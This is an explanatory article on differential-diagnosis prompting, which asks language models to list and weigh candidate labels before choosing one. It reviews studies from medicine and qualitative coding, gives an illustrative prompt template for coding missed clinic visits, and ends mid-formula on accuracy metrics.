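# Differential-diagnosis prompting: asking a language model to list alternatives before it chooses a label

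## What the prompt asks for and what it is meant to fix

A differential prompt is an instruction for a language model to list several candidate answers, give the evidence for and against each, and then choose one. The name comes from medicine, where physicians draw up a "differential diagnosis" before they settle on one disease. The prompt can also be used outside medicine when a model has to pick one label from several that look plausible.

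In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked examples, one of which shows the difference. A 55-year-old man who had a heart attack two months ago has had a dry cough and severe chest pain since the morning. He has a fever, a scratching sound over the heart and a widespread abnormality on his electrocardiogram, but his troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal. The task is to name the most likely cause.

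A direct answer gives the label with no written reasoning before it. Here it would be "Dressler syndrome", an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The differential answer first lists six possibilities: a new heart attack, a clot in the lung, pericarditis, Dressler syndrome, a tear in the aorta and inflamed rib cartilage. It then matches the scratching sound and the electrocardiogram to Dressler syndrome, and only then gives that as the diagnosis.

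Savage and colleagues wrote that second answer themselves to show the models the format, so it is not evidence that models do better this way. In their tests, GPT-4 scored about the same as with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and GPT-3.5 scored worse. The answer also gives reasons only for the diagnosis it chooses. A full differential answer would add that the normal troponin is evidence against a new heart attack, and would include the evidence against the other four. Each entry on such a list is called a candidate, and the written argument for a candidate or for the final answer is called a rationale.

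Prompts differ in how much of this they request. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models on clinical cases in Brazilian Portuguese, uses a full differential prompt. The prompt tells the model to list possible diseases, compare each with the symptoms, signs and test results, explain why it keeps or rejects each one, and eliminate the less likely ones until it reaches the most probable. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a dialogue system for taking patient histories, uses a partial version in which the model must pick exactly five diagnoses from a supplied list and give the evidence supporting each.

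### The medical practice and the error behind it

In a differential diagnosis, a physician lists the conditions that could cause the patient's signs and symptoms, including unlikely ones that are dangerous enough to need ruling out, and then uses the history, the examination and tests to tell them apart. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* divides the work into two linked steps: generating hypotheses, which is mostly fast pattern recognition, and evaluating them, which is slower and analytical. Trainees learn aids for the first step. One scheme in *Cognitive schemes and strategies in diagnostic and therapeutic decision making* splits diseases into congenital and acquired, and the acquired ones into ten classes such as traumatic, infective and drug-induced, so that a student who has thought only of infections has other categories to check.

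The closest human counterpart to the full prompt is deliberate reflection, a procedure that Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) set out step by step in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*. The physician reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that oppose it, and the findings that would be expected if it were true but are absent. The physician then names two alternatives, one at a time, repeats the analysis for each, and ranks all three diagnoses. The purpose is to avoid tunnel vision. Unlike a differential prompt, the procedure has the physician write down a favorite at the start and then challenge it.

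Physicians fear premature closure, which means committing to an answer before the available information supports one. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* summarizes an analysis by Graber and colleagues of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Faulty thinking contributed to about three quarters of the errors, and premature closure was its most common form.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 short cases, some with a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. When that finding came first, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 (on a 0–1 scale), and the students spent less time on each word, as if they had already decided. The instructions had urged them to work quickly and told them that first impressions are often correct,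 which may have enlarged the effect. The researchers also suspect that the deeper problem is missing knowledge, since physicians who know which findings distinguish similar diseases resist the distraction. If they are right, listing alternatives will do little to help a person or model that cannot tell them apart.

Language models make the same kind of error. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia, without naming alternatives or ordering a blood count, which would have pointed to the patient's acute leukemia. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah removed the correct option from medical exam questions and allowed five models to abstain. On one of the two question sets, the models still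 picked a wrong option in 55 to 81% of cases.

Handler and colleagues use "premature closure" broadly, for any answer a model gives when it should have asked a question, abstained or sent the patient to a doctor. By that definition, a model can list alternatives and still close prematurely. In one of their examples, Grok 3 gave a patient with unexplained hand tremors a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice based on far too little information.

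### Tasks with a fixed set of labels

Diagnosis is one case of structured classification, a task in which each item must receive a label from a defined set. In *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model reads a patient's story and assigns one of 49 diseases.

Social scientists face the same task when they label interviews with a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. Suppose a nurse tells an interviewer that she stopped filing incident reports because nothing ever came of them. If the codebook includes "workload", "distrust of management" and "reporting culture", the passage arguably fits the last two.

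A newer example comes from AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts their failures into ten types, including "wrong context", "premature termination", "step loop" and "invocation issue". If an agent repeats the same malformed tool call until its turns run out, "step loop" is the obvious label, but "invocation issue" may be closer to the cause. *UniACE* (2026) has a model read the whole log of a failed run and assign categories from a list of six, with a brief justification. It permits several labels per run, so a differential prompt for this task would need a last step that allows more than one.

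The results are easy to score because the correct labels are known. A differential prompt can fail because the correct label is missing from the list or because the model doesn't choose it. Coverage is the share of items for which the correct label appears anywhere in the list. Selection accuracy is the share of those covered items for which the model then chooses the correct label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of all items for which the final or first-ranked answer is correct. When a new prompt replaces an old one, a rescue is an item that goes from wrong to right, and a harm is an item that goes from right to wrong. Two prompts with equal accuracy can still differ on many items. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

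### Why the order of writing matters

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) gives the notation for classification. In a direct answer, the label y depends only on the item x and its instructions, written p(y | x). If the model first writes reasoning z, the label also depends on z, written p(y | x, z). With a differential prompt, z contains the candidates and the arguments about them. For example, if the model writes that normal troponin is evidence against a heart attack, it then uses that sentence as part of the input when it computes the diagnosis.

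Listing alternatives only works if the label comes last. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of order on grade-school math problems with two large models of the time. When the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. It was also about the same when they wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which suggests that the content mattered and not just the extra computation.

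The hope is that the model will write down an alternative it would otherwise have skipped, along with the evidence for it, and that this can change the label. But if the model already leans strongly toward one answer when it begins to write, that leaning also shapes the list and the arguments, which may then just defend a choice already made. Savage and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, suggesting that GPT-4 might be explaining its diagnoses after the fact in whatever format the prompt requested.

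The evidence for this worry comes from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, not from differential prompts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five small models. The probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case at the last token before any reasoning. On three of four tasks, each with two possible answers, the probes predicted the eventual answer with a score above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the fourth task, a set of logic puzzles, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. When the researchers pushed the internal activity toward the opposite answer, the models often switched to it and sometimes made false claims to fit it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

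Larger models that reason at length show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly require recall, probes could read the final answer long before the written text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable gradually, at closer to the pace of the written reasoning. So the hope and the worry may both be justified, for different items. The arguments probably have little effect on the answer when the model knows it at sight, but can help the model reach it otherwise.

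When a model weighs several candidates in writing, it is harder to tell from its internal activity which one it has chosen. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found this with synthetic puzzles in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before one model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that upcoming name 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting only the name the model is about to write. The pattern reversed with a different model, task and probe, so the result is a reason for caution about such measurements and not a general rule. The same puzzles also give some support to the hope that reasoning before answering improves the answer. Another of the models answered at chance level when it replied directly and got 51% right when it wrote out its reasoning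 first.

### Four related techniques

Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a differential prompt asks for a special case of it. Plain chain-of-thought doesn't specify what the steps should contain, so the reasoning may go straight to one answer. For example, the plain version that Savage and colleagues wrote for the man with chest pain goes from his recent heart attack to Dressler syndrome without naming any other diagnosis.

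*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness, and takes the most common final answer. The paper used 40 runs. Alternatives appear by chance, and each run is generated without access to the others. If most runs make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the final answer.

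Tree-of-thoughts prompting, introduced in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) by Yao and colleagues, has a model search through partial solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains the method with the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes several first moves, such as 10 − 4, rates how promising each looks and builds on the better ones. In a differential, the candidates are complete answers, and the model compares them in a single reply.

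A differential prompt has one instance of a model write every side of the case and then decide it, whereas debate divides the argument among several instances. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), each instance proposes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. In an earlier proposal by Irving and colleagues, which *Elenchus* (2026) summarizes, two AI agents argue before a human judge.

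### What the instruction adds to a model that already reasons

Many models in use in 2026 are reasoning models, which developers have trained to reason at length before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Without a differential prompt, these models usually still reason before they choose a label, in whatever form the model produces, so the practical question is what an instruction to list alternatives adds to that reasoning.

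A model may reason at length without comparing possible diagnoses. Kimi K2 Thinking, which missed the leukemia, is a reasoning model. Chen and colleagues built pairs of patient stories that are nearly identical except for the decisive evidence, which changes the correct diagnosis. GPT-5, a model from 2025, kept the old diagnosis in 52% of the pairs whose first story it had diagnosed correctly. In more than a third of its errors, it ignored the decisive symptoms. Asking for the evidence against each candidate diagnosis is meant to prevent this, but Chen and colleagues did not test that request on its own. Their remedy was a larger system that also searches the medical literature and draws on stored cases.

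## Writing the prompt, from the candidate list to the final label

Suppose a research team interviews patients who missed a clinic visit and wants to give each passage one code for the reason. One patient says, "The bus was late again and my boss had already warned me." The codebook has five codes: cost, transport, work conflict, distrust and forgetting. Transport and work conflict both fit, but a model asked directly for one code would give one of them without showing that the other was a close alternative.

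The template below sets out a full differential prompt for this task. Its wording is an illustration and has no experiment behind it.

```
TASK
Choose the code that gives the reason for the missed clinic visit.

CODES
cost: The patient could not afford the visit or the fare.
   Lost pay belongs under work conflict.
transport: The patient had no way to reach the clinic on time.
   An unaffordable fare belongs under cost.
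work conflict: A job, a shift or an employer kept the patient away.
distrust: The patient doubted the clinic, its staff or the treatment.
forgetting: The patient forgot the visit or had the wrong date.
none fits: The passage gives no reason, or gives a reason outside
   the five codes.

TIE RULE
If two codes fit and the passage does not show which reason was
decisive, choose the code for whatever went wrong first on the day
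of the visit.

PASSAGE
[paste the passage here]

STEPS
1. Candidates. List the codes that a careful coder could defend,
   three at most, in the order in which they appear above.
   If there are none, go to step 6 and write "none fits".
2. Evidence for. For each candidate, copy the exact words that
   support it and explain in one sentence how they meet the
   definition.
3. Evidence against. For each candidate, copy the words that count
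   against it, or name the part of the definition that the passage
   does not meet. If there is nothing, write "nothing".
4. Separating fact. For the two strongest candidates, name one fact
   that would decide between them. Is it in the passage?
5. Tie. If the fact is missing, apply the tie rule. If the rule does
   not cover the case, write "unresolved" in step 6.
6. Final code. Write one code, "none fits" or "unresolved", and
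   nothing else.
```

An answer in this format could look as follows. It is also an illustration and does not come from a particular model.

```
1. Candidates: transport, work conflict
2. Evidence for
   transport: "the bus was late again". The patient could not reach
   the clinic on time.
   work conflict: "my boss had already warned me". The patient
   feared trouble at work.
3. Evidence against
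   transport: "my boss had already warned me". A late bus alone
   might have meant a late visit and not a missed one.
   work conflict: "the bus was late again". With a punctual bus,
   the patient might have kept both the visit and the job.
4. Separating fact: whether the clinic would still have seen the
   patient after the late bus. If not, the bus is enough to explain
   the missed visit. If so, the boss's warning was decisive.
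   The passage does not contain this fact.
5. Tie: the late bus was the first thing to go wrong that day.
6. Final code: transport
```

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from multiple-choice exams, and most of the models are small or several years old.

### State the labels and define them

Definitions help most when the labels are similar. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters news reports and asked which of 15 actions, such as "threaten" or "protest", one party had directed at another. They scored the answers with macro-F1, an average over labels that counts both false assignments and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. With only the label names in the prompt, the models' mean score was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a codebook with examples and rules for commonly confused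 labels raised it to 0.633. For the simpler choice between cooperation and conflict, the names alone already gave 0.893, and the full codebook added only about 0.02.

This is why the template tells the model where lost pay and unaffordable fares belong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a similar method, in which each codebook states when a label applies, when it doesn't, and which cases are borderline. Most of the studies it replicates had not published a codebook, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft these parts from each article and then checked each part against the text.

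A definition often fails to override the ordinary meaning of a label's name. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved each definition in a codebook to a different label to see whether models followed the definition or the name. On 200 reports of protests, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time and kept to the original labels 57% of the time. If the clinic team wants "transport" to cover every practical obstacle, including shift times, it should probably rename the code "logistics" instead of lengthening the definition.

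Worked examples in the prompt can also outweigh definitions. When the definitions were completely reshuffled but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored at most 0.025 on the new scheme. With relabeled examples, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the dataset. A team that revises its codebook therefore has to revise its examples as well.

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes a check that needs no human-coded data. The researcher replaces the passage in the prompt with a definition from the codebook and asks the model for the matching label. If the model can't match the definition to the identical text elsewhere in the prompt, it is unlikely to apply that definition correctly to an interview.

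### Choose the candidates

With a codebook, the candidates have to come from a closed list. When there are too many possible answers to print in the prompt, the practical choice is free generation, in which the model generates the candidates itself, as a physician does.

Models reason differently when they can see the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score much higher than when they answered in free text, because they exploited information in the options. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on what the characters in a story believe, reasoning models instead improved substantially when the researchers removed the options, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. When the reasoning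 models could see the options, they often stopped working through the story and looked for superficial ways to justify them.

That result raises a concern about differential prompts, which ask for a justification of each candidate. It suggests using them when an item requires judgment between neighboring labels, and leaving them out when the answer follows step by step from the facts. The clues that Raman and colleagues describe should matter less in coding interviews, because the same five codes accompany every passage, whereas exam options are written for a single question. A team that still worries about clues in the options can use two calls, asking the model to explain the missed visit in its own words in the first and showing it the codes only in the second.

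A longer list is more likely to contain the right code but also gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) measures how accuracy changes with the number of options for Laya, a small model that returns a probability for each listed option and writes no arguments. If K is the number of options and p the accuracy, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), fall linearly by 0.68 to 0.88 for each unit increase in log(K − 1). At a decrease of 0.8 per unit, a model that is right 95% of the time with two options would be right about 86% of the time with five and 74% with twelve.

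Language models don't always lose this much accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that increasing the number of options from 5 to 11 made no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models on grade-school math. On a second set of reasoning questions, the increase significantly changed every model's accuracy, usually for the worse. Both experiments varied how many options the model saw, not how many it argued for. The template shows all five codes but limits the arguments to three.

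#### The order of the options

Changing only the order of the list can change the answer. When He and colleagues reversed the entries in their fullest codebook, 21.2% of predictions changed on a subset of 312 reports. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), which tests models on images, reversing the options changed between 3.5 and 36% of answers on most datasets and 30 to 45% on one. The direction of the bias is hard to predict because preferred positions vary from model to model, according to earlier work summarized in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026).

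A fixed order makes the labels easy to reproduce but can bias every label in the same direction. If a model favors the top of the list, where "cost" appears, "cost" will be too common across the dataset. Shuffling the list for each passage spreads the error over all the codes, which is better for counting how often each reason occurs, though any single label may still depend on the order. A team can also code a sample twice, once with the list reversed, and read the passages whose label changes.

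These experiments changed the list that the model reads. The order in which the model writes its own candidates could also matter, because the earlier arguments can influence the later ones. The template specifies codebook order so that the model doesn't automatically start with its top candidate, but this precaution hasn't been tested directly.

### Argue for every candidate

*More Bias, Less Bias* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced BiasPrompting, a method for multiple-choice questions that tests one part of the differential prompt, the arguments in favor of each option. For each option, the model receives the question and an instruction to prove in one sentence that this option is correct. It then sees the question, all the options and all the arguments, and chooses. It never has to argue against an option.

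One of the paper's own examples shows that the arguments for different answers can be too similar to help choose between them. The question is where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct answer is a bank. The argument for "bank" is that banks often use revolving doors to control the flow of people entering and exiting. The argument for "library" is almost word for word the same, and both are plausible.

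The researchers tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, when they simply answered the question and under BiasPrompting.

| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Mistral | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 5 | 65.1 → 66.0 | 50.1 → 48.5 | 27.0 → 38.7 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 2 | 63.8 → 67.7 | 57.1 → 57.5 | 48.5 → 49.1 |
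| PIQA | 1,838 | 2 | 75.1 → 74.2 | 64.8 → 64.9 | 48.9 → 54.2 |
| Date Understanding | 250 | 6 | 35.6 → 40.0 | 37.6 → 40.0 | 20.0 → 23.2 |
| Causal Judgement | 187 | 2 | 53.5 → 62.6 | 53.5 → 55.6 | 51.9 → 51.9 |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. One of the two drops was DeepSeek's 1.6-point loss on CommonsenseQA, but another table in the paper gives its score under BiasPrompting as 46.7, which would make the loss 3.4 points.

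Vu and colleagues write that all the improvements are statistically significant at the 5% level under a two-proportion z-test. The published figures contradict this. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, with average p̄, the test computes

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

and a result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. DeepSeek's gain of 0.1 points on PIQA amounts to about two questions out of 1,838 and gives a z of 0.06. Even the 9.1-point gain for Mistral on Causal Judgement falls short, because the benchmark has only 187 questions: z is 1.78, and the p-value is about 0.07. Only three of the 12 gains pass: Mistral on StrategyQA, and Gemma on CommonsenseQA and PIQA.

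The z-test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions. A paired test would suit the design better and might give different results, but it needs the number of rescues and harms in each comparison, which can't be calculated from the accuracies. Gemma's two large gains also call for caution. Its starting score on PIQA, where each question has two options, was 48.9%, about what guessing would give. Vu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if a program can extract it and it matches exactly, so part of the gain may come from better-formatted answers.

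BiasPrompting made answers less sensitive to option order. Over three random orderings, it had a higher median accuracy and a smaller spread than direct questioning for all three models. Step-by-step reasoning before the final choice didn't help consistently, and on StrategyQA it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 57.5% to 46.1%. This is a reason to keep the end of the template short, though the result comes from a weak model.

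For coding, I would expect compulsory support to cause a further problem.

The model has to argue for "cost" in the clinic passage even though the patient never mentions money, so it may invent a patient who takes the bus because a car is too expensive. False arguments can change a model's answer. The template therefore asks for arguments only for codes that a careful coder could defend, with exact quotations from the passage. A short program can check that each quotation occurs in the passage, but not that it supports the code.

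### Add objections

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) add a critic and a judge in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*. One instance of the model receives an answer and explains why it is correct. A second instance, the critic, tries to persuade the first that the answer is wrong, and the first replies. The same exchange takes place for each competing answer. A third instance, the judge, reads all the exchanges and chooses an answer.

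For the clinic passage, one instance would generate the case for "transport" and another the case for "work conflict". The critic's objection to "transport" would be that a late bus need not mean a missed visit, and its objection to "work conflict" would be that the warning mattered only because the bus was late. The sample answer above includes the same objections, but in the debate they come from a separate call with instructions to attack.

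With GPT-3.5, the debate beat every method the researchers compared it with. On CommonsenseQA it scored 79.3%, against 74.7% for chain-of-thought and 77.3% for self-consistency with seven runs. Each score comes from 300 questions, so the lead over self-consistency is six questions. The evidence is stronger on a fact-checking set of 1,835 claims, where macro-F1 was 0.676 with the debate and 0.611 with chain-of-thought.

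Fang and colleagues also removed the critic, so that the judge saw only the arguments in favor. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to 75.0%, about the level of chain-of-thought. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension set, it fell from 82.7% to 76.3%, below chain-of-thought's 78.3%. This is the best evidence here for asking for objections as well as supporting arguments, and it fits the mixed results of BiasPrompting. It doesn't show that objections work equally well when a model writes them in the same reply as the supporting arguments.

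The critic can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. On the fact-checking claims, instances that defended the false side conceded in more than 34% of cases, about 10 points more often than those that defended the true side. When neither conceded, the judge was right about twice as often as it was wrong. In tests on 100 questions per dataset, accuracy fell with more rounds of debate and with more than two competing answers. The researchers suspect that too many wrong arguments confuse the model.

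A list of only two answers may leave out the correct one, however. For questions with several options, Fang and colleagues took the most common of three chain-of-thought answers and added one other option at random. If the most common answer to a five-option question is wrong, the random one is right only a quarter of the time. So if the most common answer is right 75% of the time, the pair contains the correct option for about 81% of questions, and the judge can't do better than that. The template lets the model choose the alternatives, and it should be better than chance at finding the most plausible ones.

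### Don't ask for the wrong answers

Objecting to a candidate is different from process of elimination, in which the model picks out incorrect options until one remains. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested the basic skill behind elimination with two-option questions. They asked seven models for the correct option in one task and the incorrect option in the other, with ten worked examples in each prompt. The two tasks are logically equivalent, but every model did worse at picking the incorrect option on all four datasets.

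The gap between finding the right option and finding the wrong one was smaller for larger models. On CommonsenseQA, with written reasoning, Llama-2 13B found the right option 86.8% of the time and the wrong one 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 93.7% and 85.3% on the same two tasks. When Llama-2 models eliminated options one after another on the full questions, accuracy dropped with each round.

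Many of the faulty arguments explained why an option was correct and then labeled it incorrect. When asked about a molecule without a carbon-nitrogen bond, one model explained that carbohydrates are the right answer because they contain no nitrogen, then concluded that "carbohydrate" was the incorrect option. This mistake was common when the question contained a "not". The clinic task already involves a negation, because it concerns why someone did *not* attend. A prompt that asks which codes are not the reason would add a second one.

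Newer small models showed the same weakness in later experiments. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options. It scored 50.0% when it had to choose the right option, 33.6% when it discarded a group of options it rated as incorrect, and 28.8% when it discarded them one at a time. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, fell from 64.9% to 52.8% in one test when it had to reject three options instead of selecting one.

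Zhu and colleagues propose a method that eliminates options without asking the model to name a wrong one. The model gets the ordinary question, and a program reads the probability it gives to each option letter. Because models favor some letters regardless of content, the program divides by that general preference:

P_d(o | q, x) = P(o | q, x) / P_prior(o)

Here o is the letter, q the question and x the list of options. The program removes every option whose log-probability is below the average, and the model answers again from the shorter list. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose from 84.4 to 85.2% with three options and from 69.6 to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options. On two sets with ten options, the gains were 2.1 and 2.6 points. The method is related to the differential prompt, but it involves no written arguments and requires access to the model's probabilities. The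 results do suggest that having a model answer again from a shortlist can help.

By 2026 the accuracy gap between the positive form (choose the correct option) and the negative form (identify the incorrect ones) had nearly closed in one experiment, even for small models. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B the same exam questions in both forms. On a selection from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Qwen scored 65.5% in the positive form and 65.4% in the negative form. But of the questions it got right in at least one form, it got only 75% right in both. It answered about 9% of all the questions correctly only in the positive form, and another 9% only in the negative form.

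None of these experiments includes a leading model of 2026, and those models may no longer show the gap. Some larger models already eliminate possibilities without being asked. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen3 models turned to elimination as a rule-finding puzzle got larger, but the puzzle didn't test whether they could pick out wrong options. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to request evidence against each candidate and keep the final question positive, as the template does.

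### Separate the top two and settle the tie

The separating fact shows whether more reasoning could help the model choose between codes. In the clinic example, that fact is whether the clinic would still have seen the patient after the late bus. An interviewer could have asked, but the transcript doesn't include the answer. The model can therefore make a good case for either code, and a longer answer won't settle which is right.

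The codebook needs a rule for choosing between "transport" and "work conflict". The template's rule selects whatever went wrong first on the day of the visit, which gives "transport". A rule based on why the patient gave up on the visit would give "work conflict". Small differences in wording matter. For example, a rule that selected the earliest event overall would also give "work conflict", because the boss issued the warning before the bus was late. The right rule depends on the purpose of the study. A team advising the bus company may prefer a rule that gives "transport", while a team planning evening appointments may prefer one that gives "work conflict".

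*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) offers a way to sort such cases when a model and a human coder disagree. If the written rules clearly support the human label, the model made an error. If they clearly support the model's label, the human label needs review. If the rules are vague or contradictory, the team can clarify them. But if the decision needs a criterion that the codebook doesn't contain, someone has to make a new substantive choice. Without its tie rule, the clinic codebook would require such a choice.

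Human coders also run into missing rules. Tai and Li describe a codebook for political statements whose original coders, after several rounds of training, reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many ties in conversation without writing down the answers. Like the independent coders, a model has only the published text.

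The codebook that He and colleagues used has written rules for choosing between codes. A hunger strike counts as "threaten" if someone announces it, "protest" if it takes place and "yield" if it ends after negotiations. Peacekeepers sent to help count as "aid", not "mobilize". When the researchers added step-by-step reasoning to the full codebook, the models did no better than with the codebook alone. If many answers to the clinic prompt end in "unresolved" for the same two codes, the team should write a rule for that pair before changing anything else in the prompt.

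### Leave room for "none fits"

A patient who stayed home with a sick child has a reason that none of the five codes covers. Without another option, the model has to choose a code that doesn't fit. Models readily chose wrong answers when Handler and colleagues removed the correct one from exam questions. The added option also needs its own definition. When Tai and Li tested Llama-3.3-70B on twelve types of political violence, "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404, and the next lowest was 0.597. They warn that models can overuse or underuse a category that the codebook defines mainly by what it excludes, and recommend stating when it does apply. In the template, the option applies when the passage contains no reason or contains one outside the codes.

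"Unresolved" is for cases where two codes fit and the rules don't determine which one applies. If the template merged it with "none fits", the team couldn't tell whether a code or a rule was missing.

### One call or several

The template fits into a single call, which lets the model compare the candidates directly. But the model writes each argument after seeing the earlier ones, so an early preference can influence the rest. Separate calls prevent this because the model writes the case for "work conflict" without seeing the case for "transport". They also make it easy to give the critic its own instructions.

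Separate calls take more compute. BiasPrompting makes one call per option and one to choose, so a question with five options takes six, although the paper also describes the method as a single pass. Its arguments are only a sentence long, and with Gemma it generated fewer tokens than chain-of-thought despite the extra calls. The debate used ten calls and about 2,470 tokens per CommonsenseQA question, roughly 24 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought.

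Neither Vu and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues compared writing the same arguments in one call with writing them in several, so it is unknown whether separate calls work better. A single call is the sensible starting point for a large set of interviews. The team can reserve the separate critic for passages where reordering the codes changes the label, or where the model marks the fact needed to choose between codes as missing.

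## How a list of alternatives adds and removes errors

Two simple formulas show when a differential prompt improves accuracy. One uses coverage and selection accuracy, and the other uses rescues and harms.

### Coverage and selection

If the final label always comes from the list, the model is right only when the list contains the correct label and the model picks it:

top-1 accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy

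Suppose a direct answer is right for 70 of 100 passages, and a three-item list contains the correct code for 88. To match the direct answer, the model has to choose correctly for 70 of those 88 passages, or 79.5%. If it chooses correctly for only 75% of the 88, overall accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

When the label set is closed and the model lists all of it, coverage is 100% and everything depends on selection. The clinic template's limit of three candidates can lower its coverage. A poor shortlist can do great damage. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a test on documents that can each carry several of 100 subject labels. A retrieval program picked the 32 labels most similar to each document, and these included only 31.2% of the correct ones. Even a classifier that made no mistakes with the shortlist could reach a micro-F1 of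 only about 0.47 out of 1. (Micro-F1 counts false and missed labels across all the documents.)

Asking for a list raises coverage, the share of texts for which the model's answer includes the correct label. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), asking for all possible labels instead of one raised coverage by 18, 27 and 14 points on three datasets. The method then trains a smaller model to identify the correct label, so these figures don't measure how well the original model would have chosen from the list.

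In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models open-ended medical questions and asked for either one answer or a ranked list, without requiring arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 49.2% of the time with a single answer, and its list contained the correct answer 68.5% of the time. The 19-point difference is not a gain in top-1 accuracy, because the second figure measures coverage, which counts a correct answer anywhere in the list.

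Another of their measures, the mean reciprocal rank, gives an upper limit on how often the first item on the list was right. Each question scores 1 if the correct answer is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and 0 if it is missing, and the scores are averaged. For 10 of the 15 models, this average was below the accuracy of a single answer, so the first item must have been right less often than the single answer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was right 43.2% of the time when it gave one answer, but its first-ranked answer was right at most 33.1% of the time.

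Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice seems to have been no less accurate when it listed alternatives. A correct answer below first place scores at most 1/2, so with an average score of 58.85% and coverage of 68.46%, the first item was correct at least 2 × 58.85 − 68.46, or 49.2%, of the time, the same rate as its single answers. Stronger models may be better at ranking their own candidates, though the smaller models may also have lost points by handling the list format badly.

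### Rescues and harms

A team that already has a working prompt can also look at which answers change. Let a be the accuracy of the old prompt. The rescue rate, r, is the share of the old prompt's errors that the new prompt corrects. The harm rate, h, is the share of the old prompt's correct answers that the new prompt gets wrong. Errors make up 1 − a of all items and correct answers make up a, so

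change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

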